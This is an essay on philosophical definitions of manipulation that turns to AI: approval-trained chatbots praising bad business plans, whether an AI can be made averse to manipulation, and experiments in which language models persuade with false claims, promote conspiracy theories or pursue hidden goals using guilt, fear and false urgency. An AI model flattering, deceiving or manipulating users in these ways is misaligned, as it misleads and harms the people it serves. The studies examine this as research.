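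The judge has a defence that the customer lacks. If she can make it known beforehand that she will convict only when she is certain, the prosecutor has nothing to gain from a vague investigation. He will ask for the fingerprints, and she will convict only the thirty guilty defendants. But the threat works only if she is willing to acquit people who are probably guilty when he runs a vague investigation anyway.

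## Defining manipulation by the influencer's conduct

Some philosophers drop the irrationality requirement and judge every case by the influencer's conduct, not only puzzling ones like the prosecutor's. They ask how and why the influencer chose a particular way of influencing the target.

Their accounts are easiest to compare when two people say the same thing. Suppose Ruth and Leo each visit a different householder and correctly explain that insulating the loft would cost £600 and save £150 a year, so it would pay for itself in four years. Ruth works for an energy charity and would have advised against the job if it wouldn't save the householder money. Leo sells insulation on commission. He noticed a folder of neatly filed bills and guessed that figures would persuade the householder, but he would have used flattery or an invented scare about damp if he had thought it would work better.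 Both householders hear a sound argument and make no mistake in accepting it.

### Tracking, recklessness and negligence

Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", in a 2018 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On a natural reading, an influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. Ruth's influence does, because she would have said so if the insulation had been a waste of money. Leo would have moved on to the damp instead, so his influence doesn't track reasons, and he manipulates his householder even though he does nothing to her reasoning. The definition also explains Gorin's verdict on Trust Me, since the man would have given you bad advice if that had won your trust faster.

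The encyclopedia points out that there are several kinds of reasons, and that the definition is hard to assess until we know which kinds count. For example, an adviser might always recommend the most profitable investment, even shares in a tobacco company that his client would be ashamed to own. He would be tracking her financial reasons but ignoring her moral ones.

Marcia Baron's 2003 paper describes manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a tendency to go wrong in how much, how and for what ends one influences other people. The opposite vice is influencing them too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, quotes Baron as adding that manipulative people are arrogant, because they suppose that other people's decisions are theirs to make.

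This describes a character and is too broad to pick out manipulative acts. If Ruth phoned every evening with the same sound figures after the householder had asked her to stop, she would be overdoing it but not manipulating anyone. In 2014 Baron described the manipulator's state of mind more narrowly, as the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how one does it. Leo fits this description because he didn't care whether he misled the householder. His figures happened to be right, but he was still reckless, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even if nothing is coming.

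Baron thinks manipulators may be unaware of their aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she feels are neglecting her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan may be manipulating them without consciously intending to.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls manipulation negligent influence. The manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk without concern for the truth. A coercer, by contrast, has to think about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. Klenk's test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, as Ruth would have but Leo would not.

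So far all three philosophers seem to agree about Leo. But suppose his employer records every visit and sacks anyone who gives customers false or irrelevant information. Leo now sticks to good reasons, but only to keep his job.

| Test | Leo who would say anything | Leo who fears the sack |
|---|---|---|
| Gorin: does the influence deliberately fail to track reasons? | Yes | No, because he would say something different if the figures were different |
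| Baron: is the influencer reckless about the method? | Yes | No, because he takes care |
| Klenk: would the influencer have used the method even if it didn't reveal reasons? | Yes | No, because he would lose his job |

In explaining his test, Klenk also says that a manipulator never values revealing reasons as an end in itself. By that standard the frightened Leo is still a manipulator, although the test itself implies that he is not. The test gives the more natural answer, since customers have little to complain about if a salesman reliably gives them good reasons.

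### Does Leo manipulate anyone?

It is easier to believe that the original Leo is a manipulative person than that he manipulated this householder. If she found out what he had been willing to say, she might never let him in again, but she would have no reason to remove the insulation.

Klenk's own example seems stronger. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins their votes, though she doesn't care about it herself. But the voters depend on her after the election in a way that the householder doesn't depend on Leo. They presumably think she will stand by the policy when it becomes expensive, and they may be wrong.

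Klenk anticipates this kind of reply. He says his opponents would have to accuse the voters of breaking a rule against acting on insincere influence, which would make their definition nearly circular, because manipulation would mean getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. But his opponents don't need a special rule, because they can point to the voters' false belief about the politician, as they can in the case of Candidate Green.

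Klenk adds a second condition to handle the case of Mr Spock, the strictly logical character in *Star Trek*. If you could influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, your method would always reveal reasons, so you could never fail the first test. But Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him. He therefore says that an influencer also manipulates if the chosen method would not reveal reasons to the target.

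This doesn't solve the problem, because the proofs pass the second test too. The second test also counts some honest people as manipulators. Suppose a teacher does her best to explain a theorem, but nobody follows, and the class accepts it only because she seems sure. Her method revealed no reasons to the pupils, but she didn't manipulate them. Klenk would do better to keep only the first test and accept that nobody can manipulate Spock with proofs.

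### Kind manipulators and ordinary talk

A school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat well and isn't trying to give them a faulty attitude, so Noggle's 1996 account has trouble explaining why this would be manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* can explain it by how the manager chose the position. He chose it because it works, and would have chosen it whether or not it showed the pupils any reason to eat salad.

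Gorin's definition is harder to apply to the manager. His influence tracks the pupils' reasons, because he would have put the chips nearest if they were healthier than salad. But the pupils aren't responding to those reasons when they take the nearest dish.

Klenk thinks that whether influence is manipulative depends only on the influencer's method. A marketer whose poster lists a medicine's real benefits doesn't have to care about the goals of everyone who reads it. That seems right, but another of Klenk's examples suggests that good intentions may make a difference. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden and believes the evidence amply supports him. Bart won't trust any of it, so Kelly appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk isn't sure that this is manipulation. It should be a clear case on his own account, because a love of donkeys is no reason to vote for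 anyone and Kelly uses it only because it works.

Indifference to reasons is also very common. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and bantering friends manipulate one another, and says they often do nothing wrong. Parents often just want a small child to put their shoes on, and Klenk thinks his account explains why parents should give more reasons as children grow up. He doesn't limit acceptable influence to argument. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, so the makers of the film about texting at the wheel pass his test if they chose it to make the risk clear.

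But the test still covers too much. Suppose a cricket ball is flying towards your head and a stranger shouts "Duck!" He doesn't care whether you appreciate any reasons so long as you duck, and he would have made a different noise if that had worked better. By Klenk's test he has manipulated you. Klenk could say that the manipulation was permissible, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation at all. Baron's version handles this case better, because the shout isn't reckless.

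### Egon and the school principal

Werner criticises Noggle's 1996 view that whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideal for the target. He imagines a man, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to him. No matter how Egon plays on their feelings, he is moving them towards what he considers ideal, so Noggle's view implies that he isn't manipulating them. Yet we expect people as self-centred as Egon to be manipulative.

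Werner thinks the reverse case is even more damaging to Noggle's account. Occasionally Egon feels sympathy for someone and tells them a truth that helps them but leaves him worse off. By his own standards he is leading that person astray, so on Noggle's account his rare honesty is manipulation.

Klenk and Baron can handle Egon, who uses whatever works except in his honest moments. Another of Werner's characters, a racist school principal, is more difficult. He speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid of his own group and stop her thinking for herself. He believes that his group is superior and that his manner shows her a good reason to be afraid. If Klenk's test requires only that he care about revealing what he believes are reasons, he passes. If the reasons have to be real, someone else must decide which ones are, and Klenk has the same difficulty as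 philosophers who prefer an objective standard.

Werner also doubts that Noggle's standard is a useful guide for people who want to avoid manipulating others. Suppose an ambitious father is advising a daughter who wants a quiet life. If he asks what would be ideal for him in her place, he ignores what she is like, but if he asks what would be ideal given her values, he is no longer using his own standard. Noggle's account doesn't include a way to combine the two.

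### A concept without a strict definition

Perhaps every proposed definition has counterexamples because manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. In his 2025 book, Cohen defends a more elaborate version of this view, in which manipulation is a cluster concept and an act counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest cases.

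Cohen thinks that calling something manipulation involves seeing the influencer as operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists six features that make this comparison apt: intending to influence the person in that way, getting into the person's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

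This explains why it is hard to decide whether Leo manipulated the householder. He worked out something about how she thinks when he noticed her filing, and he wasn't open about his motives. But she got a good deal, he exploited no obvious weakness, and everyone expects a salesman to want a sale. On Cohen's view, Leo's conduct is some way from a clear case of manipulation, and no further fact settles whether he manipulated her.

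There is some evidence that ordinary people also lack a single definition of manipulation. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk describes an unpublished experiment in which he, Xun Liu and Jeffrey Hancock showed people clear cases of manipulation, including Othello's. Participants agreed that these were manipulation, but disagreed about whether the target had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk argues that a single feature must underlie these judgements, since evolution should have made us good at recognising when someone is cheating us. But the result fits Cohen's view at least as well, since people can recognise manipulation without agreeing on what defines it, just as they can with games.

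Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a nervous guest so that conversation goes more smoothly. The encyclopedia replies that people usually call an influence manipulative partly to criticise it.

### Gibert and the rights of the target

Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so she thinks we can answer the moral questions without a definition. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) describes the examples Gibert uses to support this view. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots. Gibert thinks that both make their target's reasoning worse but that neither does anything wrong, even pro tanto. It would be wrong for a negotiator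 to shame a rival by bringing up sensitive information about him, but that can be because it invades the rival's privacy.

On this view, Leo has probably done nothing wrong either, because it is hard to name a right of the householder's that he infringed.

Parmer defends the ordinary view that manipulation is wrong unless something special excuses it. He points out that Gibert's examples are controversial, since American lawyers have a professional duty of candour towards the court and rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury. He also argues that even if taunting is acceptable in basketball, this may be because the rules and customs of the game allow it. Knocking someone out is acceptable in a boxing ring, but this doesn't show that there is nothing wrong with knocking people out. Players may give up their right not to be manipulated without giving up their right to privacy, just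 as letting a guest into your house doesn't allow him to smash the furniture.

This is convincing about basketball but less so about the saleswoman, because basketball players know what kind of game they have joined, while a man buying a tie may not know that the order of the displays is part of any contest. So either she wrongs him slightly or Gibert is right about her.

Parmer also objects that people often complain about being manipulated, and Gibert has to explain why they so often misidentify the wrong. In one of her cases, Molly wants to date Tom, who is short, and truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it suspicious that Gibert adds this right just where the theory needs it, and strange that people would have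 a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

Renzo also rejects Gibert's view, and Renzo's idea that manipulation turns a person's own agency against them fits the tie buyer well. The buyer compares prices to avoid overspending, and the saleswoman has arranged for the comparison to make him overspend. He can object to that without claiming a special right to see the ties first.

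### Influence without intention

Suppose an algorithm tests thousands of notifications on an app's users and keeps the ones that bring them back, including some that would be manipulative if a person sent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible views of this case, including that manipulation doesn't require any state of mind, or that it requires intent and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate.

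Two other views fall in between. Pepp and colleagues hold that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but that technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm prefers to say that technology exerts "manipulation-like" influences. Even if the two sides agreed about everything the algorithm does to its users, they would disagree about whether a company that promised never to manipulate its customers broke that promise by using the algorithm. Pepp and colleagues could say that it did, at least in the looser sense.

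Klenk's account of negligence seems to apply directly, because the algorithm keeps a notification whether or not it gives people a good reason to return. Unlike a falling rock, which is also indifferent to reasons, the algorithm chooses among ways of influencing people, and we can ask what it would have chosen if a notification had not revealed reasons. It is less clear that an algorithm can be negligent in the ordinary sense, which implies a duty of care. The encyclopedia suggests tracing the fault to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative tactics.

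Klenk also approaches the problem from the target's side. In the film *Ex Machina*, a robot called Ava pretends to love Caleb, an engineer. He helps her escape, and she leaves him to die. Klenk thinks we can say that Caleb was manipulated without deciding whether Ava has intentions. What Iago did to Othello would have been just as bad if Iago had turned out to be a robot.

Klenk proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago's scheming is an injustice, but a bad dream about Desdemona would not be. The injustice must also be essential to the explanation. Klenk borrows David Enoch's example of a hostage who finds a piano in the cellar where her kidnappers keep her and comes to love playing. Her captivity is unjust, but she could have come to love playing in similar circumstances without the injustice, so her love of playing isn't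 manipulated.

This definition covers too much. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger does so because of an injustice, and would not have done so without it, but the mugger has coerced him, not manipulated him. The definition also doesn't specify which effects of technology are unjust. Klenk points to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by unfairly depriving a group of access to knowledge. This can happen without anyone intending it. But if a video site's recommendations lead someone to believe that an election was stolen, we still have to ask what the site owed him to decide whether this was unjust.

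The definition does sensibly suggest that Leo acted manipulatively but the householder's decision wasn't manipulated, because she would have bought the same insulation for the same reasons if Ruth had called.

Chatbots make these questions more pressing because users respond to them as if they were people. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that a system built to encourage healthier habits can still use manipulative means, and that influence may occur without any human intending it. For example, a chatbot might get a user to go running by saying it will be disappointed in her if she doesn't. This may be good for her health, but it doesn't show her why running is good for her.

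### Trained for approval or for engagement

A chatbot trained to get high ratings from users can behave much like Leo. Suppose it can respond to a question with a clear explanation or with praise. When users can check the answer, as when they run code, 80 per cent approve of the explanation and 60 per cent approve of the praise. When they can't, as when they ask whether a business plan is good, the figures are reversed. A chatbot that always picks the response with the higher approval will explain the code and praise the business plan.

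The chatbot's explanation of the code may be excellent, but it is still negligent by Klenk's test, because the chatbot would have offered praise if praise had scored higher. The user with the code has no more to complain about than Leo's householder did, but the user with the business plan may lose her savings. Developers who look only at the answers about code cannot tell this chatbot from one that explains whenever an explanation would help.

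Training for engagement, such as time spent in conversation, is probably worse in this respect than training for approval. People often approve of an answer because it gives them good reasons, so training for approval at least partly rewards revealing those reasons. A clear answer may end the conversation, so training a system to prolong it rewards less clear answers. Expert raters who mark down unsupported praise would help, as Leo's strict employer did, but only where they can recognise such praise.

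A chatbot trained on approval might have learned to explain things even when praise would score higher, just as a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' ratings may still care whether they understand. *Interpersonal Manipulation* suggests using causal models to find out whether an influencer would have chosen differently. This is easier with a chatbot than with Leo, because developers can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. If they find that it praises bad business plans and release it anyway, they are reckless in Baron's sense, whether or not the chatbot itself counts as manipulative.

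### Could an AI simply want not to manipulate?

An AI with a precise and reliable aversion to manipulating people would be safer than one that developers had to keep checking. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes looks for a definition of manipulation that could give an AI this aversion, and concludes that there probably isn't one. The definition would have to separate manipulation from good advice even when a very capable system has other goals that would benefit from blurring the distinction.

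Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we attribute the press to Bob's will rather than yours. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own. But everyone's desires have causes, and an AI that understood people well enough would see its own words as one cause among many. People also tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

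Byrnes considers several replacements. The researcher Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for making people's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even telling people plain facts can change what they want. Another option is for an AI to push people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes considers this more promising, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to want it, or whether such reflection would reach a definite result.

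He also considers an AI that gives people relevant information and doesn't care what they end up wanting. He rejects this because he wants AI to explain important and surprising truths, and nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. In his view, beliefs and desires are too closely connected for an AI to care what people believe without also caring what they want.

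Klenk's account may avoid this problem, because it doesn't require the influencer to be indifferent to the result. Ruth can want the householder to insulate her loft, as long as she wants the householder to do it because the householder sees that it pays. Similarly, an AI could try hard to change someone's mind, but only by helping them see the reasons. But a person's reasons depend partly on her values. An AI might gradually lead a woman to care more about money than about her friends, and then give her sound reasons to take a job abroad. Each step might reveal a reason that she accepts by then, yet she could still have a complaint about the whole process.

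John Wentworth replied to Byrnes that a precise concept of manipulation probably does exist. He argued that any general intelligence has to divide big problems into smaller ones, and its parts would make no progress if they kept overwriting one another's goals. There must therefore be some natural way for them to avoid manipulating each other, though he admitted that his argument doesn't show what it is. Byrnes answered that a mind isn't really made of separate agents. Someone drying a sweater for a party, for example, keeps the party in mind and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. An AI could keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way, but many people already regard that as the obvious plan.

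Developers could also train the AI on people's judgements about particular conversations, without defining manipulation. This would suit a cluster concept like Cohen's, since people can often recognise manipulation without being able to define it. Byrnes worries that a capable AI with other goals could slowly change those judgements while classing everything it did as helpful advice. His argument is about future systems that learn and pursue goals somewhat as human brains do, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models.

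## What experiments show about how AI systems persuade

Researchers can test how language models persuade people by giving one model to thousands of people, changing its instructions and comparing the results. In most of these experiments, people rate how much they agree with a claim, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again.

These experiments show what the chatbot said and how far people's views shifted, but not why they shifted. Two people may hear the same statistic and each shift by ten points, one because she judged it good evidence and the other because the chatbot sounded clever. An experiment bears on whether manipulation requires irrationality only if it can distinguish these cases, and few experiments can.

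### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the strategy they told each model to use.

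The models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to focus on facts and evidence. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their own experiences), did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

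Strategies that produced more checkable claims also moved opinions further. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across conditions. The models therefore did best with something that at least looks like rational persuasion, rather than by finding each listener's weak spot, which is what Susser and colleagues feared from online platforms.

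Many of the claims were false, though. The researchers used a language model to rate 466,769 of them, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts, 62 per cent of them accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, 78 per cent of them accurate.

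The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. One model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive for it, though this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that lies are not more compelling than the truth. He explained the false claims by saying that a chatbot that has to produce a great many facts runs out of good ones.

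Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a chatbot's replies would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The models also made about one more claim per conversation, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. By Klenk's test, these chatbots were manipulative even when their facts were good because, like Leo, the insulation salesman who says whatever works, they chose replies only for their predicted effect.

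These results don't show whether the listeners reasoned well. Someone who weighs evidence carefully should shift their views more after 25 relevant facts than after five, but so will someone who can't follow the facts and is impressed by how many there are. The experiments didn't include a chatbot that recited 25 true but irrelevant facts, a test that would have distinguished these listeners.

### Voters who had fair warning

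Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles each talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about a point and a half towards Trump. The conversations took about six minutes, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

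Again the models mostly offered facts and evidence. Scientific American reported that they were less persuasive when the researchers took the facts away. An experiment like this is better evidence of how the models persuade than a correlation between claims and persuasion.

In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

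The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). On Breakey's account, this fair warning means that the chatbot's omissions were not manipulative. A sensible voter would have discounted what she heard. But she couldn't have known that the right-wing chatbot was less accurate than the other side's, so if she discounted both equally, she would have trusted the right-wing one too much. The experiments measured how far voters moved, but not how far they should have moved after allowing for a one-sided source.

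### A quiz with right answers

It is hard to judge whether someone has changed her mind about a candidate for the better. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by using a quiz. In the study, 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others exchanged messages with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

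| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70.2 per cent |
| Paid human | 78.0 per cent | 62.4 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 per cent | 55.1 per cent | 68.8 per cent |

Claude was better than the paid humans both at helping people and at misleading them. This result may not hold generally. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other studies have found models to be no better than human persuaders, or worse.

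On average, the quiz takers did about as well as if they had worked alone. If they could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, they would have gained more from the good advice than they lost from the bad. Had they known that the persuader argued for the wrong answer half the time, they should have ignored which answer it favoured. But they knew only that the advice might or might not help, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Outside an experiment, someone who gives a fluent, detailed answer to a trivia question is usually right.

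Some quiz takers seem to have learned from experience. Claude's success fell by about one percentage point with each question, and the decline was clear only when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had once stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards, 60.5 per cent of the time compared with 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. This looks like good reasoning about an unreliable source, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who saw through Claude weren't chosen at random and may have known more to begin with.

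Claude's wording may have helped it. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14. It also used words like "completely" and "totally" more often, and this difference statistically accounted for part of its advantage. It can be sensible to look for confidence in a human adviser, who will be embarrassed to be wrong, but a model instructed to defend the wrong answer can sound just as sure.

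### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false.

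In June 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

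Several follow-up studies examined why debunking works. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, attribute the effect mainly to the factual content. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that debunking also works on people who think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

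A fourth study, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A chatbot that tailored its arguments to their values did as well as one that tailored its arguments to their information. But both chatbots also checked the facts, so the experiment can't show that an appeal to values would have worked without the fact-checking. In December, Uko (2026) reported in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that debunking also works on theories that are still spreading.

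If facts persuaded people because listeners could recognise good evidence, a chatbot should be less persuasive when arguing for a false theory than against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against it. In the first three of the four studies, the model was a version of GPT-4o.

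| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5 and 11.8 per cent |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8 and 4.5 per cent |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9 and 4.0 per cent |

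About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet the first two versions were as good at promoting them as at debunking them, so on average the listeners' beliefs did not track the truth. The largest shifts, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first study, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

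In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model made no attempt to promote it and often ended up arguing against it. This explains part of the drop in the last row of the table, so the full drop can't be taken as evidence that people are hard to mislead with true facts. When the model did try, it kept 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. Even in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with accurate claims "paltering", which is another term for selective disclosure.

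The fourth study used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and 41 to 89 per cent of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. A model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

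### Eight manipulative cues

These studies measured persuasion, but in March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published an attempt to measure manipulation, which it understands as influence that bypasses people's capacity to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

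Each participant considered a choice in one of three domains. In public policy, they said how much they supported a proposal. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious funds, one safe and one risky. In health, they chose between two fictitious food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects.

Participants were randomly assigned to three roughly equal groups. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, using manipulative cues. Another group talked to the same model with the same goal, but it was not given the cues and was instructed not to deceive anyone. The control group turned over cards with arguments on them.

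The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They also measured what people did. Participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign, invest in the chosen funds or try the supplement. Participants believed these choices were real, so the outcomes are slightly better evidence than questionnaire answers.

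| Domain | Compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to use the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and got more people to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and got more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more beliefs, with no significant difference in the other two outcomes |
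| Health | The version with cues reversed more beliefs, and the version without them strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

A second language model searched the public policy conversations for the cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only the goal. So a model may use the cues without being told to. But using them more than three times as often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions on public policy.

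This result is evidence against the idea that the cues caused most of the persuasion, but they may still have had some effect. The difference may have been too small to detect. A model that uses its replies to make people feel guilty also has less room for facts, so the loss of information may have offset any persuasive effect of the cues.

The researchers also compared conversations with and without particular cues. People changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or made participants doubt their environment. Guilt also did not help explain why people stayed when an AI companion begged them not to leave. But these are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting. To test whether guilt itself has an effect,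 an experiment would have to randomize when the model made people feel guilty.

Even a reliable count of the cues would not measure irrationality, because a truthful warning that a proposal will close the local hospital also appeals to fear.

Results also differed significantly between India and the other two countries in most comparisons, but most comparisons between the UK and the United States showed no significant difference. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, perhaps because they looked like user reviews, so the model looked weaker there by comparison.

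### One side of the case

Everyone in the DeepMind experiments heard only one side. Both versions of Gemini argued for a particular choice, and the researchers selected the control group's cards to favour one as well. One-sidedness was not among the eight cues, so a response that left out every fact against the risky fund would have counted as free of manipulation, as long as it didn't frighten or hurry anyone.

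Using one-sided cards makes the comparison between a chatbot and printed arguments fairer, but it means the experiments cannot show how much of the persuasion came from leaving out the other side. Measuring that would take a group who read or heard both sides. If the version of Gemini without the cues had moved people ten points further than a balanced conversation did, one-sidedness would probably be a more powerful tactic than all eight cues together.

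The other studies have the same gap because they mostly assigned the model a side to argue for. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which citizens change their minds after considering reliable information about many positions. An experiment can't show how close people come to this ideal if every chatbot in it argues for one side.

### A confident false statistic

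An experiment also can't show that people reasoned badly just by showing that a false claim persuaded them. Suppose Priya gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that rent control reduces house-building. A chatbot then tells her that building fell by 40 per cent in a city that introduced it. She should move to 0.8 if the figure is genuine, but stay at 0.5 if the chatbot made it up, because an invented figure is no evidence either way.

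She can't check, but she has heard that about 81 per cent of such claims are accurate, which was the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Her new probability should be

0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74.

In fact this chatbot has instructions to pile up facts, and only 62 per cent of its claims are accurate. If she had known that, she should have moved to

0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

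The figure is false, so Priya has moved 24 points in the wrong direction. Someone who knew exactly how unreliable the chatbot was would still have moved 19 points. The other five come from Priya's reasonable mistake about its reliability. A researcher who saw only that a falsehood had moved her 24 points might call her gullible, even though she had done nothing wrong.

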